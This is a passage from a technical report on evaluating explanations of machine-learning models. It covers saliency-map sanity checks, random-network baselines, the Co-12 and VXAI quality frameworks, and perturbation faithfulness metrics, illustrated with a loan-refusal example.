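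People also rationalise their decisions, often without knowing their real reasons. Freiesleben and König accept this but don't think it excuses XAI. Models also differ from people in practice, because an engineer can rerun a model with one input changed but can't do the same with a loan officer.

Users' satisfaction with an explanation does not show that it is correct. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not they are correct, so scoring higher than no explanation in a satisfaction survey proves little. Yet many studies relied heavily on users' own ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, according to a review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).

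### How common judgement by example has been

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, individual examples that the researchers may have picked because they looked good. Another measure, some form of quantitative evaluation, appeared in 58 per cent, and 22 per cent included a test with users. Fewer than a quarter of those user tests, or about 5 per cent of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. The share that relied on examples alone fell over the period, while the share with user tests stayed at around 20 per cent.

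Not all of the 58 per cent tested faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues sorted the evaluations by twelve properties, and agreement with people's prior knowledge and beliefs was one of the two measured most often, ahead of correctness. Checking how well a heatmap matches people's expectations is a test of plausibility, even when the result is a number.

These figures are now old, and the newer counts are not directly comparable with them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainability. Only 253 mentioned evaluation with people in their titles or abstracts. The team read these and found that 128 had carried out such an evaluation, or 0.7 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search required "human" or "user" close before a word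 such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7 per cent.

Many of the 128 papers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Such tests may measure only how convincing an explanation is. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

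*Position* (2026) reports a survey, with papers classified by a large language model, in which 56 per cent of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included user studies. The survey left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. If the classification is right, papers now routinely claim to test faithfulness, but the survey does not establish how good the tests were.

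### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the appearance of a heatmap can be badly misleading. The paper compared saliency maps, which is another name for heatmaps of this kind, with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no model and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird in either picture could take it as a sign that the network had recognised the bird.

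"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests heatmaps by keeping the image the same and changing the model. If a heatmap explains something a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

The weight test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either in the whole network at once, in one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer towards the input. The networks tested were Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs; two smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing; and Inception v4, trained to predict age from X-rays of children's bones.

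In the label test, the smaller networks were retrained on the digit and clothing images with shuffled labels. They memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images.

The table gives the results of the weight test.

| Method | How it computes the heatmap | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how steeply the class score changes with each pixel | Changes |
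| Grad-CAM | Combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline image and the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between them | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
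| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Barely changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | Barely changes |

For the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap from the trained network and from one with entirely random weights. In the label test, its heatmaps changed visibly but still marked most of a digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

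An explanans that stays the same when the model changes counts against the method that produced it, because it cannot contain information about what distinguishes the two models. It therefore cannot help find a fault in the trained one. Similarly, if a heatmap stays the same after someone trains the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues also explained why outlines survive. In the digit images the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, and the digit stands out whatever the network has learned. The gradient can trace edges even without this multiplication, as they showed by analysing a network with a single layer that scans the image with a small filter and sets negative results to zero. In a uniform region every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it, and therefore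 the same gradient. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

A heatmap can pass the tests and still be incorrect. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition, yet researchers sometimes treat it as sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test on a new image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But low similarity shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, and an inaccurate heatmap can depend on them too.

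### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit, and so might a heatmap for a random network that responds to whatever is in the image. The two heatmaps would then look alike even if the explanation method were perfect.

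They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group of classes, here the espresso. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. In another task, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and the heatmaps highlighted whichever one the network had learned to identify, the digit or the shape.

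Guided Backpropagation passes the test on these tasks. The evidence is example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, which is a slight weakness in a debate about the dangers of visual inspection. But Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks, so they know which object matters. They agree that a heatmap should depend on the model, and conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to show which method is better.

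### Does it depend on how similarity is measured?

For Integrated Gradients, the result of the randomisation test depends on whether the signs of the heatmap's numbers are kept. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps stayed similar when they compared only the sizes of the numbers. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the pixel rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Discarding the signs therefore removes much of the information that depends on the model. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly had defended the method on this ground.

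Binder and colleagues' main target is the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. For patches A and B at the same place in two heatmaps, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Identical patches give 1. If both variances are 0.1, C is 0.001 and the patches are unrelated, the factor is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.005. A method that printed fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result in the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration fits this, since comparing gradient heatmaps with pure noise gave an average SSIM of 0.0003. Gradients in deep networks themselves resemble noise, so the gradient may owe part of its good result to noise.

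Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the layers above cannot use it, so its score should be near zero both before and after. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. They prove that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger one in at most about 3 per cent of random draws of the weights. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising one layer left the class scores much as they were, so the heatmaps should not change much either.

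Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain why their results on the weight test differed from those on a second test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the model's output falls. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the weight test but clearly beat the gradient methods on the blurring test. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Most of the team helped to invent LRP and so have a stake in the outcome, but their argument about ignored pixels holds for any method. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods.

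This is a reasonable limit on the test, but it does not remove the problem with the X-rays. All the weights in that network were random, so trained layers could not explain the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld could answer that the bones are the right thing to highlight anyway, but a doctor looking at the heatmap still could not have told whether the network had been trained.

### Dead salmon

Random networks have produced plausible findings with other techniques too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5 per cent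 threshold about one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance.

Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with all its weights set randomly. Several of the main patterns in its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, and it detected positive reviews better than chance. Yet the random network had learned nothing about sentiment. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network responds differently to different words, so the probe itself could learn which responses go with words like "awful".

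Méloux and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same problem elsewhere:

- Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into supposedly meaningful features, found apparently interpretable features in random language models.
- Circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a network that performs a task, found circuits in random networks.
- Causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler algorithm, can also produce matches for random networks.

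Their remedy is to treat a finding as a statistical hypothesis and test it against an alternative. In the simplest version, the alternative is that a network with random weights would have given an equally good result:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and score how well the explanans fits.
2. Randomise the weights, apply the same method and score the result. Repeat this for B random networks.
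3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This gives the p-value.

Méloux and colleagues used B = 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises above 0.05.

When the test was applied to probes, those on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. In another language model, Pythia-160m, a probe for the locations of places passed in the final layers. The test can therefore confirm findings as well as reject them. With only 20 random networks, however, a failure is weak evidence that a layer contains nothing of interest.

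Méloux and colleagues call eliminating such false findings "a very low bar". Beating random networks shows that training made a difference, but the explanans may still describe that difference incorrectly. To test the claim that debt drove the refusals, the bank would need a more specific alternative, such as a model trained without the debt figures.

Their broader proposal treats an explanans as an estimate, like the estimate of an average from a sample. Researchers first choose a set of questions about the network, a class of candidate explanantia and a measure of error. The best candidate e has the smallest average error:

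L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Here q(C) is the true answer to question q about the network and the inputs of interest, S_e(q) is the answer that e implies, and D measures the distance between the two answers. For Méloux and colleagues, the explanandum is the choice of questions and the explanans is the class of candidates.

Sometimes several incompatible candidates share the smallest error, so the questions cannot be used to choose between them. Statisticians call the answer non-identifiable in such cases, and Méloux and colleagues attribute most of the false findings to this. The two missed-payment records in the earlier example are such a case, because no real application shows which record the model uses. Both answers remain possible until somebody tests an application with only one record changed. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report that uncertainty instead of presenting one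 candidate as the explanation.

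## Which qualities of an explanation can be scored?

An explanation's appearance is poor evidence that it is correct, so researchers have looked for qualities to measure instead. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation in the field largely relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They classified evaluations by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

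In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. A bank could give its loan officers a batch of refusals, half of them with explanations, and count how many wrong refusals they catch in each half. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much explanations written by people help, as a comparison.

In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might see a loan application and an explanans and predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan. Or they might just pick the better of two explanations.

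In functionally grounded evaluation, a program computes some property of the explanans, such as how many features it includes, and researchers treat the result as a proxy for quality instead of testing the explanation on people.

"Objective" means something different depending on whether the evaluation involves experts, lay people or no people at all. With experts, the objective result is how well they perform, such as how many wrong refusals they catch. With lay people, it depends on the task. Their predictions of the model's output can be checked against the actual output, but their choice of the better explanation is a preference, even if a thousand people choose and the result is a precise percentage. Without people, "objective" means only that anyone who repeats the calculation with the same settings gets the same number, which may not measure anything a reader cares about. Doshi-Velez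 and Kim therefore consider this last kind of evaluation, which they call functionally grounded, most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the proxy.

Nauta and colleagues collect arguments for leaving people out of evaluations. User studies are slow and expensive, other researchers can rarely replicate them, and the online platforms that supply participants often pay badly. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanantia, far more than people could judge. Another argument is that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the model more closely. This is a good objection to asking people what they prefer, but it applies less to measuring their performance, because a loan officer who likes an explanans but misses the wrong refusals still gets a low score.

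### From twelve properties to seven

Nauta and colleagues divided explanation quality into twelve properties, which they call Co-12 because each name begins with "Co":

- Six concern content: correctness (the explanans is true of the model), completeness (it covers the model's behaviour), consistency (identical inputs have identical explanantia), continuity (similar inputs have similar ones), contrastivity (it answers "why not?" questions) and covariate complexity (people can understand the features it uses).
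- Compactness (size), composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether it includes a measure of certainty) concern presentation.
- Context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can influence it) concern the user.

Dembinsky and colleagues wanted a list of properties that a program could score, so they dropped some, such as composition and controllability. They also merged correctness and completeness, because an explanans misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or adds an irrelevant one. The merged property doesn't distinguish between these errors, and the difference can matter. If the bank's model uses debt and postcode, a letter that mentions only debt conceals possible discrimination, while one that mentions debt, postcode and age suggests age discrimination that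 didn't happen.

Their framework is called VXAI, for "eValuation of XAI", and covers only functionally grounded metrics. A simple keyword search could not find these metrics, because Google Scholar returns over 200,000 results for "XAI". Researchers also usually introduce metrics in papers about new explanation methods, without a shared vocabulary. The team therefore searched three databases for surveys, most recently in January 2025, and followed references back to the papers that first proposed each metric. The database search contributed only 6 of the final 362 papers, while a manual search added 39 and the references 317.

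These papers contained more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in a setting or a dataset. The team merged those that measured the same property in a similar way, leaving 41 groups. It also rejected four metrics, including one that scored a heatmap by its correlation with the original image. A copy of the image would have received a perfect score.

The framework defines seven qualities in terms of the explanandum and the explanans. It uses "fidelity" for what this report calls faithfulness.

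| Quality | Requirement | Groups of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanans is short and simple | 5 |
| Plausibility | The explanans fits what people expect | 12 |
| Coverage | Every explanandum has an explanans | 2 |
| Faithfulness | The explanans reflects the model's actual reasoning | 18 |
| Continuity | Similar explananda have similar explanantia | 6 |
| Consistency | The same explanandum has the same explanans every time | 2 |
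| Efficiency | The method produces the explanans quickly and works for many models | 1 |

Some groups count towards two qualities, so the last column adds up to more than 41. Three further groups measure faithfulness in part.

Continuity requires that two applicants with nearly the same finances get nearly the same explanans, while consistency requires that one applicant gets the same explanans if the bank runs the method twice. LIME can fail on consistency because it draws its altered copies at random. Under some earlier frameworks, consistency also required different models trained on the same data to have similar explanantia. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

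The number of metrics does not show how well researchers can measure a quality. Efficiency has one group of metrics because a clock is enough to measure running time, while faithfulness has 18 partly because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it. The groups also differ in how many papers proposed some version of the metric. The median is five, and eight groups have only one. Three groups have far more: comparison with a known or annotated answer (119), removing features in order of importance (75) and the size of the explanans (51). These counts do not show how often people use a metric.

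### What a metric can be applied to

VXAI distinguishes five types of explanans, including feature attributions and surrogate models. Example explanations consist of inputs, such as counterfactuals or typical cases. Concept explanations use properties that people recognise, such as "striped", which a method detects in the model's internal activity. Natural-language explanations are texts that a model generates.

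Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 groups of metrics that researchers had used or proposed for feature attributions, 15 for examples, 11 for surrogate models, 6 for concepts and only 2 for natural language. They believe 15 more could work for natural language, but found no reports of anyone trying them. The two existing groups measure continuity and agreement with a reference answer. Agreement usually means similarity to a human-written justification, so it tests plausibility. If software had written the bank's letter by inserting the highest-scoring feature into a template, Dembinsky and colleagues would evaluate the feature attribution behind it and would not count the letter as a natural-language explanation.

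The framework also sorts metrics by the access they need:

| Level | What the evaluator needs to do | Groups of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| I | Examine the explanans, if necessary alongside the input | 13 |
| II | Observe the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 |
| III | Change the input and observe what happens | 7 |
| IV | Change or retrain the model | 6 |
| V | Use specially prepared data or a model whose reasoning is known | 2 |

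An applicant who has only her form and the bank's letter is limited to level I. Someone at the bank who can run the model could also use levels II and III. Metrics at these three levels can evaluate the explanans for her refusal. At levels IV and V, the evaluator tests the explanation method under other conditions, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they randomised a network's weights. A method that passes such a test may still give her a bad explanans.

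Two metrics seem to have been swapped between levels I and II. Level I is supposed to be independent of the model, but it includes a metric that compares the explanans with the model's output. A companion metric that compares the explanans only with the input is at level II.

### Three metrics as examples

The table classifies three of the 41 groups. Mutual coherence is the agreement between one explanation method and another.

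| | Explanans size | Neighbourhood continuity | Mutual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Parsimony | Continuity | Plausibility, and partly faithfulness |
| Types of explanans in the literature | Attributions, examples, surrogates | All except concepts | Attributions |
| Level | I | III | II |
| Sources | 51 | 19 | 19 |

For a surrogate model, size can mean the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree, and for a text it can mean the number of words. For a feature attribution e, the simplest version counts the features whose values exceed a threshold τ:

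size(e) = number of features i with |eᵢ| > τ

Suppose method A attributes 0.50, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 of a refusal score to five features, while method B attributes 0.12 to each. With τ = 0.05, the sizes are 1 for A and 5 for B. With τ = 0.15, they are 1 and 0, so B now seems more concise, although an explanans with no features explains nothing. Entropy avoids the threshold by measuring how evenly the values are spread:

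H(e) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = |eᵢ| / Σⱼ |eⱼ|

This gives 0.98 bits for A and 2.32 for B, the maximum for five features. Neither formula shows whether the model relied mainly on one feature or equally on all five.

The classic metric for continuity comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. In calculus, a function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They apply this only to nearby inputs, because nobody expects very different applicants to have similar explanantia. The score for an input x is the largest ratio within some distance r:

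L(x) = max over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A lower ratio means a more stable explanans, but the ratio also depends on the model. Suppose a refusal score rises by 0.01 for each percentage point of income that goes to debt payments, and the attribution for debt is the difference from a baseline applicant at 35 per cent. The attribution then changes by 0.01 per point, so L(x) is 0.01. Now suppose the model outputs 1 above 40 per cent and 0 otherwise. An applicant at 39.9 per cent gets an attribution of 0, and one at 40.1 per cent gets 1. The ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, and it grows without limit for pairs closer to the threshold. The attribution method is the same and exactly right for both models, but its score for an applicant at 40.1 per cent is at least 500 times worse with the second model.

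*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) expresses this dependence as a bound for an explanans that varies with the model's output:

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L_E · L_f · ‖x − x′‖

L_f is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, and L_E is the most that the explanans can change per unit of change in the output. In the debt example, the attribution changes as much as the output does, so L_E is 1 for both models and the entire difference comes from L_f.

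Several variants are meant to limit the problem. Some compare only inputs with the same prediction, which excludes pairs on opposite sides of the 40 per cent threshold. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) describes others that relate the change in the explanans to the change in the model's internal representation or output. Dividing the change in the explanans by the change in output would give 1 for both models. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) instead uses the largest change in the explanans within distance r, without dividing. This keeps the score finite at the threshold but makes the choice of r more important.

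The ratio also depends on the units of the attributions. If a method divided all its attributions by ten, its ratio would fall to a tenth, although the explanans would contain the same information. Researchers therefore often rescale explanantia before comparing them. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) notes that no value of L is desirable for every purpose and recommends using L only to compare methods.

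The maximum is also difficult to find because an evaluator has to search for the neighbour whose explanans differs most. If the search misses it, the method looks more stable than it is. For text, there may be no small changes to search through. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) that their continuous measure may not suit discrete inputs. Replacing "late" with "overdue" in an application is a small change to a reader, but its numerical size depends on how the evaluator represents words.

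A method can also become more stable by becoming less specific. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous data. The paper proves that neither method's ratio can exceed

G / (2σ)

where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit. It also means that the explanans for one applicant draws on hypothetical applicants who are less like her, which may defeat the purpose if she wants to know about her own case.

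A method scores high on mutual coherence when it agrees with a trusted reference, often Shapley values. But the interventional and conditional Shapley values for the two missed-payment records would score badly against each other, even though each pair is a correct answer to a different question. DFKI also cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that methods with the same biases may agree because of those biases. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence of faithfulness.

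### High scores for a useless explanation

A method that returns "debt" for every applicant gives no information about the model, yet it would get perfect or nearly perfect scores for parsimony, continuity, consistency, coverage and efficiency. Its explanans is as short as possible, never changes between similar applicants or repeated runs, exists for everyone and takes almost no time to produce. Many readers would also find the answer plausible, although some plausibility metrics would penalise the method for giving everyone the same explanans.

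Dembinsky and colleagues give similar examples and conclude that the qualities have to be considered together. They treat faithfulness as the foundation, followed by consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency, but they allow the order to vary by application. Putting faithfulness first makes sense because a stable or concise account of the wrong reasons can do more harm than no explanation. But faithfulness is also one of the qualities whose measurement is most disputed.

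Even a good method cannot maximise every quality at once. If a model uses forty features, a short explanans has to leave some out. If the model has a sharp threshold, a faithful explanans may change abruptly there. If the model relies on postcodes, a faithful explanans may look implausible. Some researchers combine several scores into one, but they don't agree on how to weight them.

Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, so an entropy of 0.98 bits or a ratio of 5 means little by itself. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing a method with random or naive explanations, which at least shows whether it does better than no method at all. They have not tested how the metrics behave in practice or when one metric contradicts another.

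Another problem with parsimony and plausibility is that they depend on the reader. A program can count five features, but whether five is too many depends on how much the reader knows and how long she has. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with a scientific study, where researchers can spend hours on an explanation. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). The two counts have different units, and only an experiment with people could show whether three features are easier to understand than three prototypes.

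### Methods that optimise their own score

Nauta and colleagues think the most promising direction for the field is to make quality metrics part of a model's training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already done something like this with continuity. They trained networks that produce their own explanations, with a penalty for unstable explanations, and used their continuity metric to check that the penalty worked.

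Dembinsky and colleagues warn that optimising for a metric can make it unreliable as a test afterwards, an instance of Goodhart's law. This is a common problem with counterfactual methods, many of which search for the smallest change that reverses a decision. Researchers then score them by how small the change is, which mostly tests how well the search worked. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) consider it a form of manipulation to optimise explanations for a metric without making them reflect how the model actually makes decisions.

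The harm in designing a method around the metric used to evaluate it depends on how closely that metric matches what people want. Someone who wants a short explanation isn't harmed by a method designed to produce one. A method trained to match human annotations is more dangerous, because it can learn to cite debt whenever people expect debt, regardless of what the model used. It would be fairer to evaluate the method with a metric that wasn't used to design it.

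Researchers can also change an evaluation's result without changing the explanantia, by adjusting the metric's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows that seemingly innocent adjustments can greatly alter the result across several datasets, models and explanation methods. It proposes ranking explanation methods over many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to pick a single favorable setting, but the evaluator still decides which settings to include.

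## How is an explanation's faithfulness to the model measured?

Researchers have no list of the model's real reasons to check an explanans against, so they test what it implies about the model's behaviour. If a feature attribution assigns most of a refusal score to the applicant's debt, replacing the debt figure should change the score a lot, while replacing a figure with an attribution near zero should hardly change it. An evaluator can make these replacements, run the model again and compare the results with the attribution. Metrics based on this comparison are called perturbation metrics.

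We can illustrate several of these measures with the earlier loan example, where the refusal score is 0.8 with debt and income, 0.5 with debt alone, 0.3 with income alone and 0.2 with neither. As before, v(S) is the score when only the features in S remain. N is the set of all features, so v(N) is 0.8.

### Removing features in order of importance

The deletion metric tests the order in which an attribution ranks the features:

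1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value and record the model's score.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until every feature is at its baseline.
4. Plot the score against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is better because it means that the score fell early. The insertion metric starts with every feature at its baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is better. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked features, the two areas are

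deletion = average of v(N ∖ Sₖ) over k

insertion = average of v(Sₖ) over k

where N ∖ Sₖ means all features except those in Sₖ, and the first and last points count half. The details vary, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) set out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. For images, the usual deletion metric sets pixels to zero, while insertion restores them onto a blurred copy. A variant called the area over the perturbation curve fills blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random values and averages the drop in the score.

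Some explanantia only select a set of features R, such as the words in a text that supposedly mattered. DeYoung and colleagues designed two metrics for these:

comprehensiveness(R) = v(N) − v(N ∖ R)

sufficiency(R) = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the selected features are missing, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only they remain, so lower is better, despite the name. In the loan example, all four metrics favour an explanans that puts debt first:

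| Metric | Better if | Debt first | Income first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Low | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Insertion | High | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | High | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | Low | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rate the same explanans differently. Suppose one bank refuses an applicant only if her debt is too high and her income is too low, while another refuses her if either is true. Both banks refuse an applicant with both problems, and the explanans given for each refusal is "debt". If a refusal is coded as 1 and an approval as 0, comprehensiveness at the first bank is 1, the best possible value, because removing the debt problem reverses the refusal. But sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible value, because the debt problem alone would not have led to a refusal. At the second bank both scores are 0, which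 is the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a list of selected features can be read as claiming either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. In this example, "debt" is correct for the first bank under the first reading and for the second bank under the second.

The length of the list affects the scores too. Selecting every feature gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, so evaluators have to compare lists of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each metric over lists that contain the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words.

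Evaluators must also decide how to treat features that count in the applicant's favour. If a long employment record lowers her refusal score, removing it raises the score. Comprehensiveness is then negative, whereas the prediction gap on important features uses the absolute size of the change, so the record counts as important. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, and the prediction gap to someone who wants to know everything that influenced the score.

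Most of these procedures were developed for images and need some adaptation to work on tables. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored LIME, SHAP and a third method on 32 datasets. To use a deletion metric from a standard software library, they had to reformat each table row as an image, with features as pixels. They concluded that explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution. A method's good score on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict how it will do on another.

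### Comparing predicted and actual changes

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking. An attribution of 0.4 for debt and 0.2 for income gets the same result as one of 0.59 and 0.01. Faithfulness correlation uses the numbers themselves. The evaluator repeatedly removes a random set S of n features and computes the correlation between the actual drop in the score and the sum of the attributions in S:

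Corr( v(N) − v(N ∖ S), Σ φⱼ for j in S )

A correlation does not change with constant errors or differences in scale. If removing debt, income and age one at a time lowers the score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, attributions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 have a correlation of 1 with these drops, although each attribution is 0.1 too low.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with the average squared error. Their metric, infidelity, works as follows:

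1. Draw a change I to the input x from a chosen distribution μ. For example, I may be the difference between the applicant's debt and a baseline debt, with no change to her income.
2. Multiply each attribution by the change in its feature and add up the results, φ · I. This is the predicted drop in the output.
3. Run the model on the changed input x − I. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I).
4. Square the difference between the two drops, and average over many draws of I.

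In one line,

INFD(φ) = E[ (φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

and lower is better. Because step 2 multiplies by the change in the feature, φ has to be an attribution per unit of that feature. A Shapley value is a share of a total, so the evaluator must first divide it by the feature's distance from the baseline.

*Objective criteria for explanations of machine learning models* (Yeh and Ravikumar, 2021) presents three criteria, each for a different type of explanans. Infidelity applies to attributions with numerical values, a criterion based on robustness applies to explanantia that select a set of features, and one based on decomposition applies to those that consist of examples from the data. To measure infidelity, the evaluator has to choose μ, and that choice can determine which attribution scores best.

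The simplest choice is to move every feature to its baseline at once. An attribution then has zero infidelity if its predicted changes add up to the actual difference in output. For the refusal score, shares of 0.4 and 0.2 would meet this condition, and so would shares of 0 and 0.6. No removal to a baseline tests a feature that already equals it, because the feature's change is always zero. If the baseline is the average income and the applicant earns exactly that, a method could assign any number to her income without affecting its infidelity.

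### A model that multiplies two features

The bank that refuses only applicants with both problems provides a small test case. If each feature is 1 when there is a problem and 0 when there is none, the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

The input is (1, 1), the output is 1 and the baseline is 0 for both features. Neither feature produces any output by itself, so whichever is added second always adds the whole 1, and each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at this input. The table compares the predictions of these two attributions with the actual drops.

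| Removed | Actual drop | Shapley prediction | Squared error | Gradient prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Second feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values score better when infidelity is averaged over all three removals, with 1/6 against 1/3 for the gradient. The gradient scores better when the average covers only the two single removals, with 0 against 1/4 for the Shapley values. The model, the input and the attributions are the same in both cases.

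Neither attribution is the best possible one when all three removals count equally. Giving each feature 2/3 reduces the infidelity to 1/9. More generally, let w be the weight on removing both features, with the remainder split equally between the single removals. The attribution with the lowest infidelity then gives each feature

(1 + w) / (1 + 3w)

This equals 1, the gradient's value, when w is 0, and falls toward 0.5, the Shapley value, as w approaches 1. Of the two original candidates, the Shapley values score better whenever w exceeds 0.2.

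Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Whatever the distribution of I, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit of the changes in the output to the changes in the input:

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

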